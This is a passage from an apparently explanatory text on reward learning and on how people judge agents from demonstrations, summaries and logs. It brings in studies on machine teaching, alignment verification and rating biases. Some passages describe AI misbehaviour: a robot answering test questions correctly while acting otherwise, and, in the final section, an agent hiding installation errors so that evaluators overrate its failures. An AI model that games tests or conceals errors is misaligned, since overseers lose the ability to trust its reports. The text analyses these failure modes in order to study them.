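w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

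Each possible w is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The inequality restricts w to a half-space, the set of points on one side of a plane through the origin. A comparison of two clips also restricts w to a half-space if the evaluator never errs, because preferring clip 1 means that w·(F₁ − F₂) ≥ 0, where F₁ and F₂ are the clips' feature totals.

Brown and Niekum work through a grid with two rows of three cells. The top left cell is the goal, where the run ends. The top middle cell is grey and all the others are white, so there are two weights, w_white and w_grey. An expert in the top right corner can go straight to the goal through the grey cell, or take a detour along the bottom row:

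| Route | Cells, including start and goal |
|---|---|
| Direct | white, grey, white |
| Detour | white, white, white, white, white |

The detour replaces one grey cell with three white ones. Without discounting, it would be at least as good if 3 × w_white ≥ w_grey. With γ = 0.9, cells visited later count for less, and the condition becomes

(1 + γ² + γ³) × w_white = 2.539 × w_white ≥ w_grey

The expert takes the detour, so if a white cell has a reward of −1, the grey cell must have a reward of −2.539 or less. The only other constraint that matters is w_white ≤ 0, since otherwise the expert would wander around collecting rewards instead of going to the goal.

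A demonstration that starts in the bottom middle cell is much less informative. The routes through the bottom left cell and through the grey cell are equally long from there, so the expert's choice shows only that grey is no better than white. A learner could still believe that both have a reward of −1, and would then drive through the grey cell from the top right corner. A single demonstration from the top right corner shows that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white, which already implies the weaker constraint.

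The demonstration still doesn't show how bad the grey cell is. Rewards of −3 and −300 lead to the same policy on this grid. But on a larger grid where the detour has ten extra cells, a learner who inferred −3 would drive through the grey cell, while one who inferred −300 would not. The smallest teaching set for one environment may therefore be too small for another.

### Finding the smallest set

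Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. Each example "covers" the wrong targets it rules out, and the teacher wants to cover all of them with as few examples as possible. No known algorithm solves every case quickly. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the example that covers the most remaining wrong targets.

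There are infinitely many wrong reward weights, so Brown and Niekum cover half-spaces instead. Their algorithm, SCOT, works as follows:

1. It computes the optimal policy for the true reward, and the expected feature totals for every action.
2. It lists the half-spaces that together contain exactly the weights under which this policy is optimal.
3. It removes each constraint that already follows from the others.
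4. It generates demonstrations of the optimal policy from every possible starting state and works out which constraints each one establishes.
5. It repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most constraints still missing, until none are missing.

The greedy step can pick too many demonstrations. Suppose that, of six constraints, demonstration X establishes 1, 2, 3 and 4, Y establishes 1, 2 and 5, and Z establishes 3, 4 and 6. The algorithm picks X first because it covers the most, and then needs both Y and Z, which would have been enough without X. Brown and Niekum state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but that standard guarantee applies to how much a fixed number of greedy picks covers. The standard guarantee for covering every constraint is weaker, because the greedy set can exceed the smallest one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

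SCOT improves on a method that Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes proposed in 2012, which picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of reward weights that remain possible. The earlier method estimates this volume by drawing random points and counting how many satisfy all the constraints so far. It can stop too early when two actions in a state are equally good. If the demonstrations include both actions, they imply that the two values are exactly equal, which leaves only a flat slice of the space. The slice has no volume, so the method stops, even though the slice may contain many wrong rewards.

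Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each example was a single state and the expert's action in that state.

| Selection method | Examples | Wrong actions after learning | Return lost | Time to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 random points | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million random points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 2.9 hours |
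| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 second |
| SCOT, keeping redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 seconds |
| Random | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 seconds |

The volume method stopped much too early. These figures come from Brown and Niekum's version, which stops when no further demonstration reduces the estimated volume, whereas the original stops at a threshold the user must set.

The more relevant comparison here is with random selection, which, with about the same number of examples, led to fifteen times as many wrong actions as SCOT. But both methods lost little return, so most of those wrong actions must have been nearly as good as the right ones. SCOT also needed the equivalent of one example for every five cells of the grid, which is a lot for a policy that depends on only eight numbers.

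### People as learners

SCOT's learner draws every conclusion that the examples allow. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested whether examples chosen for such a learner also work for people. Participants watched a simulated self-driving car and had to predict how it would drive in new situations. The car's driving balanced features such as its distance from other cars, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal.

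For an exact learner, the selection algorithm picked just one of 21,216 traffic situations. Every other candidate weighting would have produced a slightly different path in that situation, so a learner who could measure the path precisely could rule them all out. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers also modelled learners who rule out a weighting only if its best path looks clearly different from the one they saw, along with several other kinds of imprecise learner. The algorithm chose a new set of examples for each kind.

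The results cover the 161 participants who passed an attention check. For each of six test situations, participants picked one of four paths and said how confident they were, and they lost points for confident mistakes. The examples chosen for the learner who compares paths by eye worked best, and significantly better than the single example chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). The comparison looks somewhat stronger than it is, though, because this was the best of five alternatives. Most of the other four did little better than the single example, even though they showed people more driving.

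Eight random situations were a tougher comparison. The best set of chosen examples scored higher than these, but not significantly (p = 0.23), and the single example seemed to do worse than the random ones. This seems to be because people overgeneralised. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to assume that it always merged in front. In situations where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. An exact learner would have known from the first example when the car would merge behind.

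Huang and colleagues then added examples until each of the car's strategies appeared at least once. This set did significantly better than the random situations, but only barely (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every strategy did not do significantly better than the random situations. People seem to need examples that are varied as well as informative, and a method that minimises the number of examples tends to remove variety as redundant.

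People may also generalise without inferring a reward. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* compared examples selected for a learner who infers a reward with examples selected for one who copies the action taken in the most similar state. Each of the 147 participants saw one of these sets and predicted an agent's actions in new states. In a task based on HIV treatment, with the disease and drugs disguised, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases. Participants shown the examples selected for copying predicted 45% of actions correctly, compared with 33% for those shown the other set and 25% expected from guessing.

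In a grid task, people answered 38% of test questions correctly with one set of examples and 37% with the other. Accuracy varied much more with how they reasoned, from 66% for those who described inferring the agent's goal to 27% for those who described copying similar cases. In simulations with the same examples and test questions, learners of the type the examples were chosen for got 78% to 100% right, and learners of the other type got 11% to 22%. People did better than the mismatched learners but far worse than the matched ones, so neither type of learner is a good model of them.

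Even people who do infer a reward may compare the demonstration with different alternatives than the algorithm does. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid mud. A viewer learns that mud is worse than two extra moves, but not how much worse. Next, the robot reaches mud that would take four extra moves to avoid, and the viewer expects another detour. When the robot drives straight through instead, the viewer learns that mud isn't as bad as they thought.

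Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't model this expectation. For each state along the robot's path, it computes what would happen if the robot took one different action and then carried on optimally. The resulting paths may begin to avoid the mud and then go through it anyway, which no sensible viewer would expect. Lee and colleagues instead sample rewards the viewer might still believe in, work out the path the robot would take under each, and pick the demonstration that rules out the most.

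They tested this with 216 people, who watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three tasks and then predicted the robot's path in new situations. Overall, the new method made no significant difference compared with the standard one. It raised accuracy on hard questions from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, and people found its demonstrations more tiring to follow. In theory, both methods' demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards to the same region, so the differences in accuracy must come from how people learn, which the size of that region doesn't measure.

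A teaching set that works for one evaluator can mislead another who has different beliefs about what actions do. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, prove that if a demonstration leaves out even one state, there can be two learners with different beliefs of this kind who derive different policies from it. For example, suppose one evaluator thinks a robot's shortcut always works and another thinks it usually fails. If both see the robot take the shortcut, the second may conclude that arriving quickly earns the robot little reward.

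### Testing a policy with a few questions

One can also use the half-spaces to test a policy after training. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test. They count a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward from every state. The test should pass every aligned robot and fail all the others, with as few questions as possible.

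Suppose the robot acts optimally for some reward of its own, and this reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. Write w′ for the robot's weights. The robot is certain to be aligned if, for every action a that is optimal for the human and every action b that is not,

w′·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

The inequality is now strict because a robot whose weights are all 0 would satisfy the version with ≥, but it would have no reason to prefer any action. On the small grid above, a robot passes if w′_white < 0 and w′_grey < 2.539 × w′_white. If w′_grey is exactly 2.539 × w′_white, the detour and the grey route are equally good for the robot, so it might take either.

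If the robot can report its reward weights, the tester needs only one question. If it can report only the reward of a given state, the tester needs to ask about at most one state per feature and can calculate the weights from the answers. The tester can also ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers. On a map of an island, where the goal was worth 50, each ordinary cell −1 and each water cell −50, two such questions were enough. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary cells, and the other that it preferred ordinary cells to water.

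Two questions are enough only because the tester assumes that the robot has a single weight for water and always acts on it. Under that assumption, a robot that prefers land to water in one comparison does so everywhere. The tester also has to assume that the robot's answers reflect the reward it acts on, because a robot that had learned to pass tests could give the right answers and still drive into the water.

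Without these assumptions, no finite test is enough. If the tester can only put the robot in a state and watch what it does, a robot that makes a random mistake 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 such checks. Brown and colleagues prove that observing actions can never establish exact alignment with certainty, even if there are only a few states and actions.

They therefore compared three ways of choosing which states to test. The first tested critical states, where the best action's Q-value is much higher than the average action's. These Q-values come from the human's reward instead of the robot's, so the test includes road crossings even if the robot doesn't know that cars are dangerous. But many states are critical for the same reason, so many of the questions were redundant. The second method tested the states along SCOT's demonstrations, which took fewer questions and was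 almost always right. The third tested one state for each constraint that wasn't redundant. It needed the fewest questions but passed more misaligned robots than SCOT did.

One theoretical result seems even more favourable. If the tester can build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it, two environments are enough to check that a robot with its own reward will be close to optimal in every environment with the same states and the same human reward. Learning the robot's reward to a given precision is harder, because the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states. But a complete policy shows what the robot would do in every state, which is much more than a few excerpts show. The proof also requires the robot's reward to be very close to the human's. For a loss of return of at most 1 with γ = 0.99, the two rewards may differ by no more than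 0.005 in any state.

In all of these cases, the tester knows the human's reward. Brown and colleagues also tried to write a test for when nobody knows it, using a driving simulation. They collected preferences between pairs of trajectories, kept only the pairs that weren't redundant, and checked whether a robot gave the same answers. When a program with a hidden reward supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly. One of these tests had only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. A pilot study with preferences from people produced a test that was right 72% of the time. The method saves evaluators work only if they can reuse the test on many policies, since they have to answer 100 questions to produce a test with six.

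### What a small teaching set takes for granted

A few well-chosen examples are enough only if the learner can represent the target. In the earlier hazard example, a teacher shows the robot taking the detour, which is as long as the shortcut but uses 4 more units of energy to avoid a contact. If the learner has no feature for contacts, it can detect only that the robot chose to use the extra energy, so it infers that the weight for energy is 0 or higher. If the teacher also shows the robot choosing the lower-energy of two safe routes, the learner infers that the weight is 0 or lower. Only 0 fits both examples, so the learner will ignore energy as well as hazards. Both examples were correct and would have been useful to a learner with the right features.

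People can also reason from the wrong features. In the grid task in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, the researchers told participants that the agent responded only to tile colours, but some still thought it was heading for the centre of the screen.

Brown and colleagues point out that a linear reward isn't as restrictive as it sounds, because the features can come from a neural network. But the more a learner can represent, the more examples it needs. SCOT picked more demonstrations as the number of features grew. A learner that can make a separate exception for every situation has to be shown every situation, like the learner with the 500 junctions. In principle, a large neural network is close to such a learner. In practice it generalises from far fewer examples, but nobody can list the rewards it might learn, so nobody can work out which examples would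 rule out the wrong ones.

A small set also depends on every label being right. Each example in a minimal set does something that the others don't, so no other example can make up for a mistake. If an evaluator wrongly labels the 640-gram parcel as too heavy, the learner concludes only that the limit is below 640 grams, and the 641-gram parcel adds nothing. With the 17 examples that SCOT typically needed and an error rate of 10%, there is only a 17% chance that all the labels are right. The best examples for teaching a threshold are also the hardest for people to label, because they lie right next to it. Mistakes do less harm to a reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry loss because it never rules anything out completely, but for the same reason it needs many more answers than the teaching dimension suggests.

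### Preference labelling has no teacher

Machine teaching also assumes that whoever selects the examples knows the target. SCOT's first step is to compute the optimal policy for the true reward. Designers who could do that for a backflip wouldn't need to ask people to compare clips. The evaluators may recognise a good backflip, but they can't write down the reward weights an algorithm would need to calculate the best queries. The designers therefore have to select queries under uncertainty, for example by using disagreement between several reward models to guess which of the evaluators' preferences are still unknown.

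Teaching results still give a useful limit on how well such rules could do. Goldman and Kearns prove that a learner who picks its own questions cannot guarantee finding the target with fewer questions than the teaching dimension. If a shorter list of questions and answers identified the target, a teacher could use that list too.

Brown and Niekum used SCOT to estimate the fewest demonstrations that inverse reinforcement learning needs. On 100 random ten-by-ten grids, they compared several rules by which a learner can choose the state where it wants to see a demonstration. Choosing the state where the learner was most uncertain about the right action did no better than random choice after many queries. Choosing the state where the learner's current best guess risked losing the most return came close to SCOT, so a better rule could have gained little more on these grids. However, SCOT's greedy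 sets can be larger than necessary, so the true minimum may be lower.

Researchers could run the same check on preference queries whenever they use a program as the evaluator, because the true reward is then known. If a selection rule needs 1,000 comparisons on a task where a teacher would need 20, a better rule might save a lot of labelling, although part of the gap is unavoidable because only the teacher knows the reward in advance. If the teacher would need 800, the designers would do better to give the learner more suitable features or to get more information from each answer.

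Policy summaries are closer to teaching, because the policy already exists and the person selecting the excerpts can examine it. But that person may not want viewers to learn the truth about it. A learner who trusts the teacher can infer more from the same examples. Brown and Niekum built a learner that infers which reward would have led a good teacher to choose exactly the demonstrations it was shown. In a robot ball-sorting task, this learner learned faster from SCOT's demonstrations than one that considered only whether each action was optimal. It also draws conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. A viewer who reasons this way will take a summary without failures as a sign that the policy rarely fails, which is a mistake if the selector has an interest in hiding them.

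## Judging a whole policy from selected excerpts

Even an honest selector can give viewers a false picture, because the best excerpts for answering one question about a policy may be misleading about another. Clips of crossings alone show the delivery robot's policy B failing about five times as often as policy A, at 10% of crossings compared with 2%. If neither policy fails on the pavement, the ratio is the same over a whole run. But only one step in 100 is a crossing, so A fails at 0.02% of all steps and B at 0.1%, a hundredth of the rates in the clips.

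An evaluator can choose between A and B from the ratio alone. But to decide whether either is safe enough to use, they need the true rate, which they can't work out from clips of crossings without knowing how common crossings are.

Even a comparison between policies can go wrong if they reach crossings at different rates. Suppose policy C fails at 6% of crossings but takes a route with 20 of them. C looks safer than B in clips of crossings, but over a whole run it fails 1.2 times on average, while B fails once.

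### Weighting clips by their chance of selection

Survey researchers face the same problem when they deliberately interview many members of a small group. They correct for it by giving each answer a weight of one divided by the person's chance of selection. The same method, inverse-probability weighting, works for clips:

estimated failures = sum over the clips shown of (failures in the clip / chance that the rule selects the clip)

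Suppose a program records 100 runs of policy B, which contain 1,000 crossings and 99,000 pavement steps. It shows the evaluator each crossing with probability 1/20 and each pavement step with probability 1/1,980, or about 50 of each. If the evaluator finds five failures, all at crossings, the unweighted failure rate is 5%. Weighting counts each failure as 20, which gives 100 failures in 100,000 steps, the correct rate of 0.1%.

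Weighting clips to correct for how they were selected works only if the program knows each clip's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. A rule that always shows the five most important states gives all other states no chance of appearing, so weighting cannot recover what happened in them. Designers can fix this by adding a few random clips, but the resulting estimate may be very noisy.

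For example, suppose B also fails at 1 in 10,000 pavement steps, which adds about ten failures to the recording. In 199 samples out of 200, the evaluator sees none of them, and the estimate stays near 100 when it should be 110. In the remaining sample, the evaluator sees one pavement failure, which counts as 1,980 failures and raises the estimate to about 2,080. The estimates are right on average, but that doesn't make an estimate from a single sample reliable.

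Researchers use related weights to estimate a new policy's performance from old records. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies them to records from a health-advice chatbot. The best of four policies scored an estimated 0.304, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlapped with those of the other three. These weights correct for which actions the chatbot took, not which excerpts someone chose to show, but the estimates can be imprecise for the same reason.

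Weighting also needs a separate judgment of each clip. A person who watches a whole summary and gives one overall rating has already combined the clips in some unknown way that no formula can undo, so it matters how people form such ratings.

### What viewers make of missing situations

Before their driving study, Huang and colleagues used the game Pong to test whether viewers notice when a policy's critical states leave out something important. They put together sets of critical states by hand instead of training policies, so that each set had at most one flaw. In one set, the paddle made a wrong move. Another left out situations where the paddle has to move up immediately to reach the ball, which suggested that the policy would miss such balls. Two others included situations that weren't really critical, and one set had no flaws. A control group saw no states but was told that the policy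 won 95% of its games.

The 72 participants rated how much they trusted the policy, whether they would use it and whether it needed their help. Compared with the flawless set, the wrong move made all three ratings significantly worse (p < 0.0001), but the missing situation did not significantly change any of them.

Participants also said whether they would take control in six situations, two of which were critical. Those who saw a set with a missing or an unnecessary state tended to take control more often in the critical situations. This is a weak sign that they had noticed these flaws, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the flawless set said they would take control in a critical situation, even though they had watched the policy handle a similar one correctly.

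Each of the six groups had only about 12 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. A viewer who has seen a paddle return one ball may reasonably expect it to return others. It is less reasonable to assume that a self-driving car handles red lights correctly when its summary contains none.

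Psychologists have found a similar weakness in a task where people knew exactly what was missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short descriptions of six legal disputes. Some students also read the arguments for one side, and others read the arguments for both. Each student then estimated how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff. The arguments added no facts to the descriptions, and the researchers reminded the students in every case that the jurors had seen more than they had.

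| What the students read | Average estimate of votes for the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Description only | 10.3 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 |
| Both | 11.3 |

One-sided arguments thus moved the estimates by nearly three votes out of 20, depending on the side. The effect was largest when the two sides had about equally strong arguments. Students who had read only one side were also slightly more confident, giving narrower ranges for the number of votes. But their estimates were no more accurate than those of students who had read both sides, and were less accurate if they had read only the plaintiff's arguments.

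In another experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked people to judge the relative strength of the other side, which greatly reduced the bias. The equivalent for a policy summary would be to ask viewers how the policy is likely to behave in situations they haven't seen. Nobody seems to have tested this on judgments of agents, or to have repeated the original experiment with clips. The results may not carry over, because lawyers argue to persuade, while a clip records something that happened. The remedy would also be harder to apply, because everyone knows that a dispute has another side, but someone would have to think of an unseen situation, such as a red light, before asking viewers about it.

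### Showing where two policies disagree

Viewers are less likely to overlook such a gap if they see two policies in the same situation. For example, a viewer who sees one car stop at a red light and another drive through it doesn't have to notice that anything is missing. Summaries made separately for each policy rarely allow this comparison. Two good policies may also have the same most important states and act the same way in them, so their summaries look alike even if the policies differ elsewhere.

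Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, developed an algorithm that looks for states where two agents would act differently. It runs one agent, the leader, and checks in every state what the other agent would do. When the two disagree, the algorithm lets the other agent take over for a few steps and records the result, then returns to the state where they disagreed and continues with the leader. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

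This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many are trivial. Two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks each disagreement by how far apart the agents end up:

importance = | value of the leader's end state − value of the other agent's end state |

The value of a state here is the sum of the two agents' estimates. Since one agent's Q-values may run from 0 to 10 and another's from −500 to 500, the program rescales both to between 0 and 1 before adding them. Suppose policy A waits for a car at a crossing and policy B drives on. A few steps later, A is safely across, while B is in front of the car.

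| End state | A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is safely across | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| B is in front of the car | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The importance is 0.8, even though B estimates little difference between the two outcomes. As with combined importance scores, using both agents' estimates doesn't help if both trained on the same faulty reward model. If both drove on, there would be no disagreement to show. This kind of summary can help someone choose between two policies, but it can't show that either is acceptable.

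Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger. The best agent scored 110,000 points on average, and the others scored 55,000 and 50,000. One group saw where each pair of agents disagreed, with both agents on screen at once. The other group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. People who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs.

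People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries often rejected the best agent because it seemed indecisive. Amitai and Amir trace this to a single clip in which the frog jumped back and forth between logs. As with the ghost in the Pac-Man study, one memorable clip influenced how people judged the whole agent, but this time it misled them.

In a second experiment, 45 people answered questions about the agents' driving styles on a simulated motorway. Disagreements led to significantly more correct answers than HIGHLIGHTS in one comparison, mostly because one agent's HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show it only in the bottom lane, although its reward was for keeping its distance from other cars. Disagreements had a similar problem with an agent that tried to keep a clear space ahead. The summary showed this agent only when its lane was empty, so it drove fast and looked less careful than it was. A summary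 of five clips can misrepresent a policy in ways that neither selection rule was designed to prevent.

In the Frogger experiment, people who saw disagreements also saw the agents side by side, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of situations.

### Judging whether an update helped

A later study, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), separated these two changes. It tested whether people can tell if their own feedback has improved an agent. The agent moved around a small board, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and losing 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants, who knew these scores, watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The program then chose the pre-trained policy that agreed most with their corrections so far.

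Participants went through this five times. They knew that an update could make the agent worse, and all but one group could reject it. The analysis covered 280 people in four groups:

| Group | What people saw after an update | People |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | A message, with the update adopted automatically | 69 |
| Same board | Old and new policies on the board where they had given feedback | 62 |
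| Random board | Both policies on a board drawn at random from 18 | 76 |
| Contrast board | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The contrast group was significantly better than every other group at choosing the policy with the higher average score on the 18 boards. The random-board group also saw the policies side by side, so the choice of board must have contributed to this advantage.

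The contrast board's advantage was largest for harmful updates. When the new policy was worse on average, people who saw the contrast board made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the same board (p = 0.0002). For helpful updates, its advantage was minor.

The pattern changed when Solomon and colleagues judged each choice by the original board alone. For updates that improved play, the same-board group was right 89.8% of the time and the contrast group 77.7% (p = 0.004). The groups did not differ reliably for harmful updates. To learn how an agent behaves in one situation, people should watch it in that situation, but it may behave differently elsewhere.

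The same-board group's 42% is worse than guessing, possibly because of how the program picks updates. It favours policies that agree with the corrections people made on that board, so an update is likely to look better there than it is overall. In the group that only got a message, 74% of updates improved the score on the feedback board, but only 65% improved the average over all 18 boards.

Better choices also led to better agents. The final policies in the contrast group scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the group that couldn't reject updates. Participants then decided whether to play a game for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. In the contrast group, but not in the others, the people who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't.

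Satisfaction was again a poor guide to accuracy. The three groups that saw the policies were about equally satisfied, and the same-board group felt most strongly that it had learned how its feedback had changed the agent. The main comparisons also appear to treat a person's five choices as if they came from five people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. This probably doesn't explain a difference as large as that between 72.7% and 42.0%, but the smaller differences are less certain.

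### When the largest difference misleads

The program found the contrast board by comparing the two policies' true scores on all the boards. This is like machine teaching, where whoever picks the examples already knows the answer. In practice, designers would have to estimate the scores with a learned reward model or the agents' own Q-values, so the quality of the contrast board would depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

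Even with the true scores, the board with the largest difference may favour the wrong policy. Suppose an update is better by 2 points on 17 boards and worse by 20 on the last. It is better by 14 points in total, but the viewer sees only the board where it is worse and rejects it. The viewer can just as easily accept an update that is worse by 1 point on 17 boards and better by 10 on the last, because the one board shown hides a total loss of 7 points.

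There may be a good reason to reject the first update. If the loss of 20 points represents an injury, for instance, some people would not accept it in exchange for small gains elsewhere. But then the average score is the wrong measure of quality, and the designers should change the measure instead of relying on the choice of board to compensate.

Inverse-probability weighting offers a way to keep most of the benefit of contrast without this bias. Instead of always showing the board with the largest difference, the program can draw boards at random, with chances proportional to the size of the difference. For the first update, the differences add up to 17 × 2 + 20 = 54. The bad board therefore has a chance of 20/54, or 37%, and each good board has a chance of 2/54. To estimate the average difference, the program divides what the viewer sees by the number of boards times the chance of selection:

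- bad board: −20 / (18 × 20/54) = −3
- good board: 2 / (18 × 2/54) = +3

The program draws a good board 63% of the time, so the average is 0.63 × 3 − 0.37 × 3 ≈ 0.8, the correct value. All boards now count equally, so viewers only have to say which policy did better on each one. With enough boards, a majority of their answers will favour the right policy. A single board would still mislead them 37% of the time, but this method needs only a third as many boards as drawing them with equal chances to reach the same precision.

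A patient evaluator could watch all 18 boards. The method would be more useful in a simulator with millions of possible starting positions, where nobody knows the true differences in advance. The program could then use rough guesses to set each position's chance of selection. The weighted estimate would still be right on average as long as every position could be selected, but viewers would have to judge how large each difference is. Solomon and colleagues didn't test anything like this, so it is unclear whether people could make those judgments well.

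### Peaks and endings

Viewers who see a fair selection may still give some moments too much weight in an overall rating. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *From Experience to Memory* describes the 1993 study that first tested this, in which people watched short film clips and moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Their strongest feeling and their feeling at the end best predicted how they rated the clips afterwards.

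Duration seems to matter surprisingly little. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes another early experiment, in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They also did a longer version, which added 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Most people found the extra 30 seconds painful too, but less so. When choosing which version to repeat, people tended to pick the longer one, although it involved more pain in total.

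*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from such studies. The peak and the end together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall ratings, while duration had almost no effect. However, the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and the end did. The peak-end rule therefore doesn't show that people ignore everything else, especially since an experience with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too.

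The rule also seems to depend on strong feelings. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of ordinary days in which the average over the day best predicted how people rated it, and they largely ignored the end. Watching a robot carry parcels is more like an ordinary day than holding a hand in cold water, so the effect may be weak for most clips of agents.

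Endings did matter in a direct test with a robot. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a table. It succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Everyone saw the same videos, but the failures came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. People rated the robot after each video, played a short memory game and then rated it overall. These are the average scores for competence, on a scale from 1 to 7:

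| Position of the failures | Average of the six ratings | Overall rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| End | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The order made no significant difference to the average of the six ratings, but people who saw the failures last gave the robot a much lower overall rating and trusted it less. Failures at the beginning had no worse effect than failures in the middle.

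Some of this effect may be reasonable. A robot that succeeds at first and then fails twice in a row may have developed a fault, which would be a good reason to trust it less from then on. A lower rating of how competent it had been across all six tasks is harder to justify. The study doesn't test the effect of peaks, because everyone saw the same worst moments. With about 18 people per group and only one robot, it also can't show how large the effect of endings would be for other agents.

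The evidence on peaks is less direct. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated the empathy of an AI system throughout 695 conversations. Conversations with a poor turn had overall ratings more than one standard deviation lower. But a poor turn also lowers a conversation's average, and the other turns in those conversations may have been worse too. People were also rating empathy rather than the quality of a policy. A proper test would compare summaries with the same average quality but different worst moments, and nobody seems to have done this for agents.

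*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections of a robot arm by 120 people to study how people's opinion of a robot changes before they correct it. One model assumed that this opinion falls steadily. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumed that it rises to a peak and then drops. The first model predicted the timing of corrections more accurately, with an average error of 0.94 seconds in one set of tests, compared with 1.11 seconds for the second. This is at most weak evidence against the peak-end rule, because the rule concerns how people rate an experience after it is over.

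If peaks and endings affect comparisons of clips, they are another reason people may not judge by partial return. But an evaluator who mostly remembers the last second of a clip may give the same answers as one who cares about where the ending will lead, so a preference for clips that end well doesn't prove a memory bias.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) tries to reduce such bias by showing two videos side by side on a loop, with no time limit. People can rewatch any part they have forgotten, but the paper presents this as a partial remedy, and the worst moment may still stand out.

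For summaries with several clips, the results from Luebbers and colleagues suggest asking for a rating after each clip and letting a program combine the ratings. This would largely remove the effect of order, and the program could also weight each rating by the clip's chance of selection. But Luebbers and colleagues warn that people get bored or tired if asked the same questions too often, which limits how many clips they can rate.

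## Judging a trajectory when part of it is hidden

Rating each clip separately doesn't help if evaluators can't tell what happened in it, as when OpenAI's robot only appeared to grasp an object. Agents that work on a computer create the same problem, because people usually read a log or a final message instead of checking the machine. Lang and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns from evaluators who can't see everything that happened.

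In their model, an evaluator sees an observation, such as a log, and assigns a probability to each trajectory that could have produced it. The evaluator uses these probabilities to work out the expected return for each of two observations, then chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return similarly depends on the evaluator's guess, but about what will happen after a clip rather than what happened during it.

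### The observed return

The observed return is the return an evaluator believes a trajectory earned, given only what the evaluator saw:

observed return = sum over possible trajectories of (believed probability × true return)

Suppose an agent has to install a program, and its log shows only errors. If the log shows none, the evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that the installation succeeded, worth 10, and a 30% chance that it failed and the agent hid the error, worth −5. The observed return is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, slightly better than a hidden failure, because the user at least knows that the program is missing.

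| What happened | Log | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Quiet | 10 | 5.5 |
| Failure, error hidden | Quiet | −5 | 5.5 |
| Failure, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |

With enough comparisons, a standard reward model learns the values in the last column, up to a constant. The evaluator prefers the log that shows no error to the log that shows one more than 99.99% of the time, so the reward model scores a hidden failure 9.5 points above a visible one, although the hidden failure is 1 point worse. More comparisons wouldn't correct this, because the evaluator would keep giving the same answers.

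The effect on training depends on which policies are available. Suppose half of all installations succeed and the agent's policy can be to show errors, hide them, or show errors and also print a long log that proves any success. Users dislike reading the long log, so a success with proof is worth only 8. The table compares the trusting evaluator above with a suspicious one, who thinks a quiet log means success only 30% of the time.

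| Policy | True average return | Observed by trusting evaluator | Observed by suspicious evaluator |
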